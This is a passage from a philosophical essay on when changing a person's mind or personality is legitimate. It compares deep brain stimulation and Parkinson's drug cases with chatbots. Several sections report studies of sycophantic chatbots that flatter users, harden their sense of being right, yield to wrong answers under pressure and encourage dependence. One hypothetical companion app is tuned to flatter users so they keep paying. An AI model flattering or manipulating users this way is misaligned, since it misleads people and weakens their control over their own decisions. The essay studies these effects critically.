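George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported two of the main experiments in 2014, with 130 and 201 participants. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both with 803 Americans. In one, each participant read about four changes for the better (such as a deadbeat parent reforming), four for the worse (such as a good parent becoming a deadbeat) and four neutral ones (such as someone preferring a different kind of computer). For each change, they chose whether it came from the person's true self ("the deepest,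 most essential aspect of this person's being"), from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

The other experiment used changes with a political slant. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change was the person's true self emerging. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as ceasing to deny global warming, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. Both groups read the same descriptions of imaginary people, so the difference must have come from the readers. The difference was much larger than in the original study.

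Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols found something similar about identity. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes their online survey, in which people treated moral traits as more central to who someone is than other mental faculties. FORRT's register of repeated studies, *The essential moral self*, lists one attempt to reproduce the result, which succeeded. The finding fits the complaints of Adrian's wife, which were about how he treated other people, not about his records.

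The bias has limits. Participants in Lee and Feldman's experiment still attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self, and some found the abrupt changes in the stories confusing. Janet could regret her loss of interest in other people and still regard it as her own. The experiments do show that two observers with different values can sincerely apply this test to the same facts and get different results, but they don't prove that there is no true self. As Pugh and colleagues observe, a person's true self could be bad even if people seldom think so.

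A defender of the dual-basis account could reply that her own values don't matter, because she only asks which values the patient has held for a long time. That works when the patient's values agree, but when they conflict, somebody has to decide which ones to count. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest that if a patient's values are unstable and only one set is widely accepted as reasonable, doctors have some reason to treat that set as hers. This would clearly guide a doctor treating a woman torn between staying thin and getting well. Pugh and colleagues see a danger of disguised paternalism, because the doctor could overrule what the patient wants while claiming to respect who she really is.

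An AI system using this test could do the same to millions of people. Suppose one user leaves a church after talking to a chatbot and another joins a church. A system that judges like the average liberal in the experiment will be more likely to count leaving as self-discovery and joining as distortion, while one that judges like the average conservative will lean the other way. The experiments don't show whether language models have this bias, but the models learn from text written by people who do. The risk is practical because some classifiers for AI conversations already refer to a user's "authentic values".

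### Who the three users really are

In the meat case, a vegetarian may think that the change reveals the man's real compassion, while the man's brother, who runs a steakhouse, may think that a computer has made him less himself. The dual-basis account gives a better answer than either, because it depends on whether the man's earlier values gave him a reason to change. If he already hated cruelty to dogs, an argument about pigs could give him such a reason. The change can then be authentic even if it alters a core attitude and concern for animals comes to organise his whole life.

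The companion's user can defend herself as many of the DBS patients did, by saying that she was always guarded with her friends and that the chatbot is the first companion with whom she can be herself. Her friends answer, like Adrian's wife, that they no longer recognise her. Her old values may not settle the dispute either, if she has always wanted both to be a loyal friend and to have affection without effort. DeGrazia's condition about alienating influences is more useful, because she might well find the chatbot's influence alienating if she learned that the company had tuned its flattery to keep her paying. But then she would be objecting to what the company did, and her objection would be just as strong if the chatbot had made her more herself.

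The coach passes easily, because the drinker sees his craving as an intruder and losing it serves values he already has. That seems the right result, but it depends on accepting his description of himself, and other users could describe themselves in the same way. Suppose a religious man says that his attraction to other men isn't who he really is, and asks the coach to help him stop feeling it. The coach has good reason to refuse, since attempts to change people's sexual orientation have a record of failure and harm, but that reason has nothing to do with his true self. Lee and Feldman classed a change from homosexuality to heterosexuality as conservative. Going by their results, a conservative judge would be more likely to find this man's true self in his faith, and a liberal judge in the attraction he wants to lose.

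## Judging by approval afterwards, and by comparing choices with the influence on and off

Observers who look for a person's true self tend to find their own values there. It seems more respectful to ask the person. On this test, a change is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards, on reflection. Having a child passes, because most parents are glad of how it changed them. So does the recovery of most of the Dutch OCD patients who felt more themselves after deep brain stimulation. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer hold that the ethics of a personality change depends only on whether the patient thinks it good or bad.

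Later approval can't be necessary for an influence to be legitimate, though. A man who learns that his business partner has been stealing from him may wish for years that nobody had told him, but the friend who told him did nothing illegitimate. It is harder to say whether approval is enough.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it is to approve of one's own desires. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt imagined two addicts who crave a drug and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. Only the willing addict identifies with his craving.

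Frankfurt also held that it makes no difference how someone came to identify with a desire. Alfred Mele's best-known objection, from 1995, is a case about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very long hours because she values philosophy above everything. Beth is just as talented, but she cares about other things too and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values, erasing her competing ones. When Beth reflects on her new life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

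*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses another of Mele's examples, in which brainwashing makes a good person do something bad. Richter replies that she still acts intentionally, and that she is autonomous in the limited sense that she can plan and carry out actions. The same is true of Beth, who may plan a brilliant career. Frankfurt could add that Beth deserves the credit for her books, since his subject was freedom and responsibility. But none of this excuses the dean, because whether Beth is responsible for what she does now is a separate question from whether he wronged her by changing her.

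John Christman's amendment to Frankfurt deals with the dean more directly. Christman also requires that Beth would not feel alienated from her values if she examined how they arose, with her judgement undistorted by drugs, hypnosis or the like.

This test gives the right answer if Beth finds out about the dean and is furious. But she might be grateful, since the work now means everything to her, and the brainwashers could have installed the gratitude along with the values. Christman can say that such gratitude doesn't count, but then applying the test requires knowing which of Beth's judgements the brainwashers have tampered with, and anyone who knew that would have little need to ask whether she approves.

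Christman's question is still better than Frankfurt's, because few real manipulators are as thorough as the dean's. A salesman who talks a widow into buying a boat may make her love the boat without making her approve of his methods, and she can find out what they were.

### What patients notice about themselves

An endorsement test also assumes that people know how they have changed. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, suspected that some patients don't. They gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients at an Oslo hospital before surgery and after three months of stimulation. On a scale measuring how readily someone acts without thinking ahead, relatives' ratings of the patients rose, while the patients' ratings of themselves did not change significantly.

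That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers added the impulsiveness questionnaire late, so only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times. The relatives' ratings did not differ significantly from the patients' own, which can happen when one group's scores rise just enough to be statistically significant and the other's rise slightly less. The patients also noticed some change, rating themselves as less persistent than before, which Pham and colleagues regard as another side of impulsiveness. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some of their findings may be due to chance.

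Other patients have agreed with their relatives about most of the changes. In the survey by Scharfenort and colleagues, most of the DBS patients and most of their relatives reported lower extraversion and higher neuroticism. But Lewis and colleagues found that twice as many caregivers as patients noticed a change of personality. These findings suggest that patients often notice how they have changed, but not reliably enough for their approval to settle whether the change was legitimate.

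Mania is a clearer problem because it typically raises a person's mood, energy and confidence, so a manic patient may be delighted with a change that is ruining him. *Becoming more oneself?* makes this objection to Synofzik and Schlaepfer, who want to rely on the patient's judgement, which the stimulation can impair.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. His behaviour was chaotic, he had grandiose ideas about himself, and he had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. His doctors considered him incompetent to make his own decisions.

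When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's. He could live either in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks acceptably.

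After an ethical review, the doctors let him decide with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and the ward, so a psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal committal order.

The man's approval afterwards could not have justified this outcome, because even if he was pleased with his life on the ward, he was by then too ill for his approval to count for much. The justification was his consent beforehand, which was unusually well informed. He had lived in both conditions, so he didn't have to guess what either was like, as someone deciding whether to become a vampire would. But he made the choice while unable to leave his bed, and that may have affected his judgement, just as the stimulation did.

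Philosophers disagree about what his choice expressed. Walter Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy. If autonomy is what matters, the doctors were right to wait until he could reason, but it is disturbing that he used his autonomy to give it up. Felicitas Kraemer thinks authenticity mattered more to the patient. If she is right, he may have preferred to feel like himself, even if that left him unable to run his own life.

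Richter finds this kind of disagreement somewhat speculative and points out that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of one patient. A plainer explanation is that the patient wanted to get out of bed. He could prefer walking to lying still without believing that he was more truly himself when he could walk.

### Users who like being flattered

Few chatbot users are manic, but an AI can also affect the judgement a user needs to evaluate it. Researchers have studied this mainly through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily or flatter them.

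In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

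Flattery may not have caused all of the difference. According to their 2025 preprint, the researchers told the other version to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap may come from people who disliked being scolded. The 800 quarrels were also private, so no one knows who was really at fault. Cheng and colleagues' other two experiments help with this second problem, because they used written disputes in which readers of an online forum had already judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants who imagined being that person and read a sycophantic reply felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other.

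Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and in the live chats they used such words about equally often for both versions. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises similar results from other settings. Rathje and colleagues found that conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. These people also came to see themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and rated the sycophantic responses as better.

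People may still prefer a sycophantic chatbot after comparing it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The majority may have been right that the sycophantic chatbot was pleasant to talk to, but their choice doesn't show that it was good for them.

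*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests that a chatbot can lose approval by refusing to give in to a user who is wrong. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one language model that differed in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. The version with no special instructions did so 59.6% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the version told to put accuracy first at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the version with no special instructions.

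Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so these participants were not knowingly choosing falsehood. The accurate version may simply have been less polite. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without instructions, but that model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions where a neutral model would be expected to agree half the time.

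Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied approval outside the laboratory by classifying more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values. The low ratings are partly circular, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify those conversations. The high ratings are more troubling for an endorsement test, because a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't think his beliefs have been distorted and so has no reason to complain.

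Approval also matters in training, because developers use people's ratings to build preference models, which score a chatbot's possible responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out responses that would weaken a user's control over his own decisions, and sampled 32 responses to each. Picking the highest-scoring responses did little to change how often the responses would weaken that control.

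People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations above the others for sycophancy. Asking "did it flatter you?" is therefore more informative than asking "are you satisfied?" But judging by approval afterwards still fails, because people who notice flattery may like it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users condemned the flattery they noticed, while others valued the validation and said it helped their mental health.

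### Asking the patient twice

If an influence can distort a person's judgement, one remedy is to ask them again without it. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose this for patients with brain stimulators. Before an important medical decision, a doctor would ask for the patient's choice with the device on and again with it off, leaving enough time in between for the effects to fade or build up. The doctor can go ahead if the answers match, and a mismatch is called an on/off discrepancy.

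Meier and D'Sa distinguish two ways the device can matter. One is a threshold effect, which moves a patient above or below the level of decision-making capacity the law requires. The man on the psychiatric ward had capacity only with the stimulation reduced or off. Margaret, a patient Meier and D'Sa invented, has capacity only with it on, because without it she has seizures that stop her retaining and weighing what she hears. Since stimulation can either give or remove capacity, Meier and D'Sa advise doctors to try the opposite setting whenever a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity.

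A supra-threshold effect is harder to spot, because the patient has capacity with the device on or off but chooses differently. Their example is another invented patient, Ruth, whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She develops bowel cancer, and surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that would try to remove it. She understands both options equally well with the device on or off. With it on, she finds the risks and long recovery of the harder operation unacceptable. With it off, she feels more confident and leans towards the harder operation.

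An ordinary capacity assessment would not detect this, because Ruth passes it both times. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to decide which answer to follow.

The surgeons could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, which is the simpler operation if her device is normally on. She would probably live with the result in that same state, so she would be more likely to go on accepting it. But if her doctors later had to reduce the stimulation, she might recover her confidence and wish she had tried to have the cancer removed.

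Following her latest choice would lead to the harder operation. This is close to what doctors do now, and it gives a patient the most time to think and gather information. But her latest choice may come from a state she has been in for only a few hours, so it could be a poor guide to what she wants most of the time.

Following her earliest choice would bring back the simpler operation. It would also require changing the law of England and Wales, where an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity. She had the least time to reflect on that choice, and it depended on how the device happened to be set when she first saw a surgeon. Even if nothing about Ruth were different, her earliest and latest choices would have been swapped if the stimulator had been off at her first appointment and on at her second.

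The fourth strategy is to let Ruth respond to her own earlier answer. The surgeons write down her choice and her reasons word for word, change the state of the device, wait, and ask her again. They then show her what she said before and ask whether it changes her view. This takes a lot of staff time. Ruth will also remember the first conversation, so her second answer won't be independent of it. And patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into a single story that makes sense to them.

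Finally, the surgeons could redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states. Extra nursing during recovery might make the harder operation acceptable to her even when her mood is low. But they can offer only what is medically possible, and if they keep removing options until her two choices match, she may be consenting to the only plan left.

If Ruth still gives two answers after seeing both sets of reasons, she can't choose between them from a neutral state, because her device is always either on or off. Clinicians rarely know a patient well enough to judge which answer fits her life story better, and a relative who does would bring in their own views, as Adrian's wife did. The answer Ruth gives with the device off isn't necessarily the real one either, because a person who has had a stimulator for ten years may regard its effects as part of who she is.

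Meier and D'Sa decline to choose a winner, since that would require a theory of the authentic self. The fourth strategy still seems the best of the five, even though it cannot always produce a single answer. It shows Ruth that her fear of the operation comes and goes with a current, which she could not have learned by thinking harder. She can take that into account whether the current is on or off.

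They also set limits on the procedure. A patient with capacity may refuse to switch the device off and still keeps the right to decide. Doctors should be more careful when the stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, since switching it off could cause extreme distress or put someone in danger.

### Asking a chatbot's user twice

Meier and D'Sa wrote for doctors, but the same procedure could work for some decisions people make with a chatbot. Suppose the companion's user is thinking of cancelling a holiday with two old friends and has talked it over with the chatbot every evening for a week.

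1. She records her choice and her reasons in her own words. The chatbot should not write the summary, because it could make her reasons sound better than they were.
2. She removes the influence as far as she can. She might stop using the chatbot for several days, put the question to a fresh session that has no record of her, or ask an adviser to argue for going.
3. She answers the same question again, with the same options, before she rereads her first answer.
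4. She reads both answers side by side and decides. If they differ, the software can point that out, but it should not tell her which answer is really hers.

The second step is the hardest because the possible replacements remove different things. A few days' pause removes the mood of a late-night conversation. A fresh session removes whatever the chatbot has learned about pleasing her, but the chatbot may flatter her again from the start. The model in Naveed and Fain's tests often agreed with users without being instructed to.

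An opposing adviser adds an influence in the other direction. If she changes her mind after hearing from one, she may have escaped the companion's flattery or merely given in to a good debater. An adviser who takes no side may not avoid the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. It may be more useful to give her evidence that nobody has selected to suit her. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people looking for a hidden rule found it nearly five times as often from unbiased examples as with an ordinary chatbot. For the holiday, the equivalent might be her own messages from the last three trips, including those she sent when she was having a good time.

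Two different answers are also weak evidence that the influence caused the change, since people change their minds for many reasons. Suppose 100 users answer a question twice, a week apart, while still using a chatbot, and 20 of them change their answer. Another 100 stop using it for the week, and 30 change theirs. Removing the chatbot then accounts for roughly 10 of those 30 changes, but nobody can tell which 10. A company could learn from such a trial that its product affects people's decisions. A single user who gives two different answers learns only that her decision is less settled than she thought, though that may be reason enough to put off cancelling the holiday.

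The procedure is too laborious for most conversations, such as one about the date of a battle. It suits important decisions that can wait, such as leaving a job or cutting off contact with a brother.

### What stays after the chat is closed

Ruth's doctors can remove most of the stimulation's effect by switching off the current. Meier and D'Sa think their check wouldn't be feasible after electroconvulsive therapy, because the treatment's effects last too long after the session. Talking to a chatbot is more like electroconvulsive therapy than DBS in this respect, because much more of the effect remains after the conversation ends.

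Memory is the most obvious thing that remains after the influence is turned off. The companion's user will remember being told that her friends don't appreciate her, and she may repeat it to the opposing adviser as her own opinion. Beliefs last too. Going by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up of people whom GPT-4o had persuaded, if a chatbot had shifted her view by 10 points, about 4 points of that shift would remain after a month's pause, so her answer with the influence off would still partly reflect it.

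People's feelings towards a chatbot can build up even if it remembers nothing. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people into four groups, three with different kinds of chatbot and one without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, but people who had the sycophantic version still felt more and more understood by it.

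Her circumstances may have changed as well. If her friends have stopped inviting her out, she will be alone during a week without the companion and will probably want it back. That is weak evidence of what she would have chosen a year ago. Like the man who had to decide from his bed, she would be giving her "off" answer in a bad situation that she has good reason to want to escape.

Some of a chatbot's effects on a user should last after the chatbot is gone. If it has taught her that two of her medicines are dangerous together, no sensible check would try to remove that knowledge before asking which pills she wants to take. Comparing her answers with and without the chatbot can therefore detect only influence that depends on its continued presence, such as excitement, momentum or the wish to please it. The comparison can't detect a lie she still believes, and it shouldn't treat true information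 she has learned as improper influence.

### The three users, asked again

The man who gave up meat will probably say he is glad he did, and he can accept how it happened, since the assistant only argued honestly. He passes both Frankfurt's version of the test and Christman's. If he still thinks eating meat is wrong when someone asks him a week later, after a good conversation with a cattle farmer, that is further evidence that he was not just swayed in the moment. The question has to be about what he thinks, because he might still like sausages and eat one at a barbecue, and feeling bad about it would not show that the assistant had manipulated him.

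The user approves of her companion, so a simple endorsement test would accept influence that most people would object to. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that her approval is weak evidence, because people approve of chatbots that flatter them whether or not the flattery does them good. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, but a user who felt less satisfied might blame her friends and think even better of the chatbot.

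Christman's version does better here, as DeGrazia's similar condition did, because many users would presumably object once they knew why the company had tuned the flattery. Some wouldn't mind, and if they had understood the facts and thought about them calmly, the change would pass the test. Asking her both while she is using the app and while she is off it might help early on, when a weekend with her friends is still enough to remind her why she likes them, but after a year her answers off the app would mostly show that she misses the chatbot.

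The drinker is Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and he endorses the change both before and after it. He also has an on/off discrepancy that the coach doesn't cause: he wants to stop on Monday morning but wants a drink outside the bar on Friday night. His usual state, his latest choice and his earliest choice could each support a different decision, so the fourth strategy suits him best. The coach could show him on each day what he wrote on the other.

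That comparison has to come before the exercises. If they work, alcohol will disgust him on Fridays too, and his answers will agree because one of the two desires has gone. He will very likely be pleased. But suppose ten years later he wants to enjoy a glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding. He can't know from his approval on the day the coaching ended whether he could ever enjoy alcohol again.

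## Judging by whether the person can still change course

Under one possible test, changing someone's mind is illegitimate if it impairs their ability to direct and correct their own later development. This test is based on people's abilities instead of their opinions, because liking a change is different from being able to reverse it. The drinker may be glad that alcohol disgusts him and still be unable to get his old taste back, while someone who hates her new job may be free to resign tomorrow.

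In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the researcher Nora Ammann proposes a version of this test for AI. A change in a person's values is illegitimate, Ammann argues, when the person lacks the ability to determine and "course-correct" it, or faces a significant obstacle to doing so. Ammann gives the example of two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens for weeks, free to give up at any point, until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what makes Elsa's change illegitimate.

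An AI could reduce someone's control over her own tastes without anybody intending it. Ammann's example is an assistant that guesses what its user wants to eat. It will guess right more often if she always wants a burger and fries, so it may come to steer her away from trying anything new. A commenter replies that a system could also gain by making people less predictable, and that clickbait may already do this. Narrower tastes are therefore at most a warning sign. This test protects a person's ability to change course, and a woman who eats burgers every day still has that ability if she could happily eat Thai food tomorrow.

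### Staying the author of one's life

Baylis reached a similar position by thinking about patients with brain stimulators. In *I Am Who I Am*, she argues that disrupting a patient's life story doesn't in itself threaten her identity. But stimulation does threaten it, she thinks, when it undermines the patient's agency so badly that she can no longer contribute meaningfully to authoring her own life. Baylis gives the example of patients who begin to gamble compulsively after deep brain stimulation, which she attributes to the current's effect on their brains rather than to choice.

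That is a high threshold. A patient who gambles away her savings but still chooses her friends, politics and doctor is contributing a good deal to her own life, yet something has gone badly wrong. Ammann's "significant obstacle" is vaguer but is a better test, because it can apply to one part of a life at a time.

Baylis also describes a patient who shows how this test differs from asking for approval. Helmut Dubiel, a philosopher with Parkinson's disease, lost his tremor after surgery but acquired a speech problem, and wrote that the operation had replaced "the plague with cholera". He could walk when the current was high, but people couldn't understand him, and lowering it made his speech clear but left him depressed and hardly able to move. Dubiel was dissatisfied with the treatment overall, so a test based on approval would count against it. But he could still change course, because he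 learned to adjust the current himself, turning it down when he needed to speak and up when he needed to walk. Baylis reports that this restored his pride and his authority as a professor.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"*, Goddard goes further than Baylis and argues that the debate about whether DBS threatens identity obscures what matters. She would judge a treatment by its effect on the skills people use to govern themselves, such as working out what they want, acting on it, and trusting their own judgement. Stimulation can damage these skills or restore them. It presumably restored them in the patient it freed from the compulsions that dominated her day.

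Goddard objects that accounts based on endorsement neglect how people came by their values and treat inner conflict as a failure of autonomy. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her sick father. She doesn't wholeheartedly endorse either desire, but she is thinking, asking for advice and changing her plans as she learns more. Frankfurt's willing addict is at peace with his craving but couldn't give up the drug if he tried. By an endorsement test, he is more autonomous than the woman. A test based on agency gives the opposite result, which seems right.

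### Gambling on a Parkinson's drug

The clearest medical example is dopamine agonists, a class of Parkinson's drugs that includes pramipexole and ropinirole. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and the response to rewards, and these drugs imitate it. The usual explanation is that the disease at first damages the brain's reward circuits less than its movement circuits, so a dose that loosens a patient's stiff arm can overstimulate the circuits that respond to winning, sex, shopping or food. Some patients develop impulse control disorders, in which they keep giving in to an urge despite the harm it does them.

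To measure how common these disorders are, researchers in the DOMINION study randomly selected 3,090 patients during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and binge eating (*More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, NEJM Clinician). About 17% of those taking an agonist had at least one disorder, compared with 7% of those who weren't.

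Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues first presented the rates for each disorder at a conference, and MDedge reported them. Compulsive buying was the most common, at 7.2% of patients on an agonist and 2.9% of those not on one. Binge eating followed (5.6% and 1.7%), then compulsive sexual behaviour (4.4% and 1.7%) and gambling (3.5% and 1.6%). The four rates for patients on agonists add up to 20.7%, more than the 17% who had at least one disorder, so some patients must have had more than one.

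DOMINION assessed patients at only one point in time, so it can't show that the drug came before the gambling. Doctors also tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to these problems anyway. A company that sold the drug supported the study, but it had little reason to want this result. Rates also vary between studies. In a later survey of 805 patients at a single centre, 65 (8.1%) had an impulse control disorder, most commonly gambling or hypersexuality. This figure is hard to compare with DOMINION's 17% because the survey began with a questionnaire and presumably included patients who didn't take agonists as well as those who did.

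Taking the drug away gives better evidence that it is responsible. Doctors usually lower the dose or switch the patient to another drug, and the urges often fade over the following weeks or months. This doesn't work for everyone. Some patients have trouble moving without the agonist, and stopping it can bring on anxiety, low mood and a craving for the drug.

Patients often hide the behaviour out of shame, and some say afterwards that they knew it was ruining them and couldn't stop. The elderly man whom stimulation made hypersexual said much the same once his urge had passed. A person who has lost her family's savings has an obvious motive for saying she couldn't stop, so what she did at the time matters. Suppose a retired bookkeeper who has never gambled starts taking pramipexole and begins playing online slots at night. She sets herself a limit of £20 and breaks it. She gives her bank card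 to her husband, then orders a new one. She has tried twice to change course and failed, and her husband can see this without a theory of her true self.

Adrian, the Dutchman who took up Johnny Cash after DBS, acquired his new taste suddenly and could explain it no better than the bookkeeper can explain her gambling. But there is no report that he tried to play a Rolling Stones record and couldn't, or that he spent the rent on CDs and hid the receipts. If he had, his case would look much more like hers. This test gives a better explanation than the true-self accounts did of why his love of country music seems harmless.

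A gambler who never tries to stop is harder to judge. Suppose the bookkeeper's neighbour takes the same drug, plays the same slots and says that he has never had so much fun. He has never tried and failed to stop, but he may still be unable to. His wife could watch how he responds to reasons to cut back. He is probably still in control if he plays less in the month when the boiler breaks, but probably not if he keeps playing after the bank writes to him about the house, even if he says he is having fun. He could also be a reckless man who enjoys risk, and lowering the dose would be one way to find out.

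### Measuring agency

Interviewing people about their agency is quicker than waiting for a crisis. In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (2021), Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues offer questions for people with brain implants. They think researchers have too often studied responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust separately, although a problem with one can cause problems with the others. Their "agency map" links each of the four to an ability. The third column below paraphrases some of their questions, and the fourth adapts each to a chatbot.

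| Dimension | Ability | Question for someone with an implant | Adapted to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Controlling what one does | Do you sometimes feel that you share control with the device? | When you talked until 2 a.m., had you meant to stop earlier? |
| Privacy | Negotiating other people's access | Do you help decide who has access to information about you? | Could you keep a secret from the chatbot if you wanted to? |
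| Authenticity | Connecting one's past, present and future selves | Do you feel able to shape who you are and want to be? | Have you dropped any plans since you began using it, and do you know why? |
| Trust | Trusting oneself | Do you trust yourself when you are using the device? | Would you make this decision without asking the chatbot? |

Trust belongs on this list because people need to know what to believe before they can correct what they're doing. Schönau and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined woman, Rachel, who controls a robotic arm through electrodes in her brain. When she shakes a visitor's hand, he cries out in pain, but the arm's sensors register a gentle grip. If she can't tell which to believe, she can't correct her grip. A chatbot user has the same problem if she no longer knows whether her friends are unkind or she only thinks so because the chatbot has said it every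 evening.

The questions measure how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have. Schönau and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may become more impulsive without noticing. They also present the tool as an outline that researchers would need to adapt to each device and group of patients. Walton (2022) used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, to shorten an agency questionnaire so that researchers could compare groups of patients. A score based on patients' own answers will still miss changes they haven't noticed.

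Richter's deeper objection is that the map needs an underlying account of autonomy. Schönau and colleagues treat agency, the capacity to act, as more basic than autonomy, since nobody can govern her own actions unless she can act. Richter treats autonomy as more basic. Sugar dissolves in water, but it doesn't do so on purpose. What a person does counts as action only if she can take a stance towards it, for instance by asking whether she should be doing it, and that already involves autonomy.

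Richter distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose the means to a goal, which a car's driver-assistance system has. Strategic autonomy is some freedom to choose goals within a larger plan, as when a self-driving car chooses a detour. Moral autonomy is recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, and Richter thinks no machine has it. A patient can let a device take over operational decisions fairly safely. She can also hand over strategic decisions, as long as she can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device does.

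Richter borrows an example from Schönau and colleagues that shows why this condition matters. Cora, another imagined patient, has an implant that detects signs of depression in her brain and automatically increases the stimulation. At an old friend's funeral, it treats her grief as a symptom and suppresses it. She feels nothing and wonders whether she ever cared about her friend. If she doesn't know the device has acted, she may change her view of the friendship for no good reason.

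Whether agency or autonomy comes first matters little for this test. Richter's condition is more useful because someone can check each part separately. An off switch may let Cora interrupt the device, but if she doesn't comprehend the device, she won't know when to press the switch. This suggests that a person needs more than one of the four abilities, although Richter joins them with "or".

### When relying on a chatbot becomes a trap

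A person can rely on something and still be in control. A blind man who uses an AI to read his post depends on it heavily and can do more as a result. Losing a skill is not always a wrong either, since few people who own a calculator mind being unable to do long division by hand. The loss matters here when the person needs the skill to reconsider the influence itself. A woman who has a chatbot word every difficult message to her sister may find after a year that she can't write one alone. If she also asks the chatbot whether she relies on it too much, she has lost an independent way of finding out.

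Recent experiments on companionship and flattery measure something weaker than an inability to stop. Cheng and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot were more willing to use it again. This could be an early sign of dependence, but people are also willing to return to things they simply enjoy. The researchers measured this intention after a single conversation, before anyone had tried to stop.

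The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted long enough for a habit to form, yet the flattered group did not spend less time with other people. But the researchers told participants how often to talk to the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether participants would have struggled to cut down.

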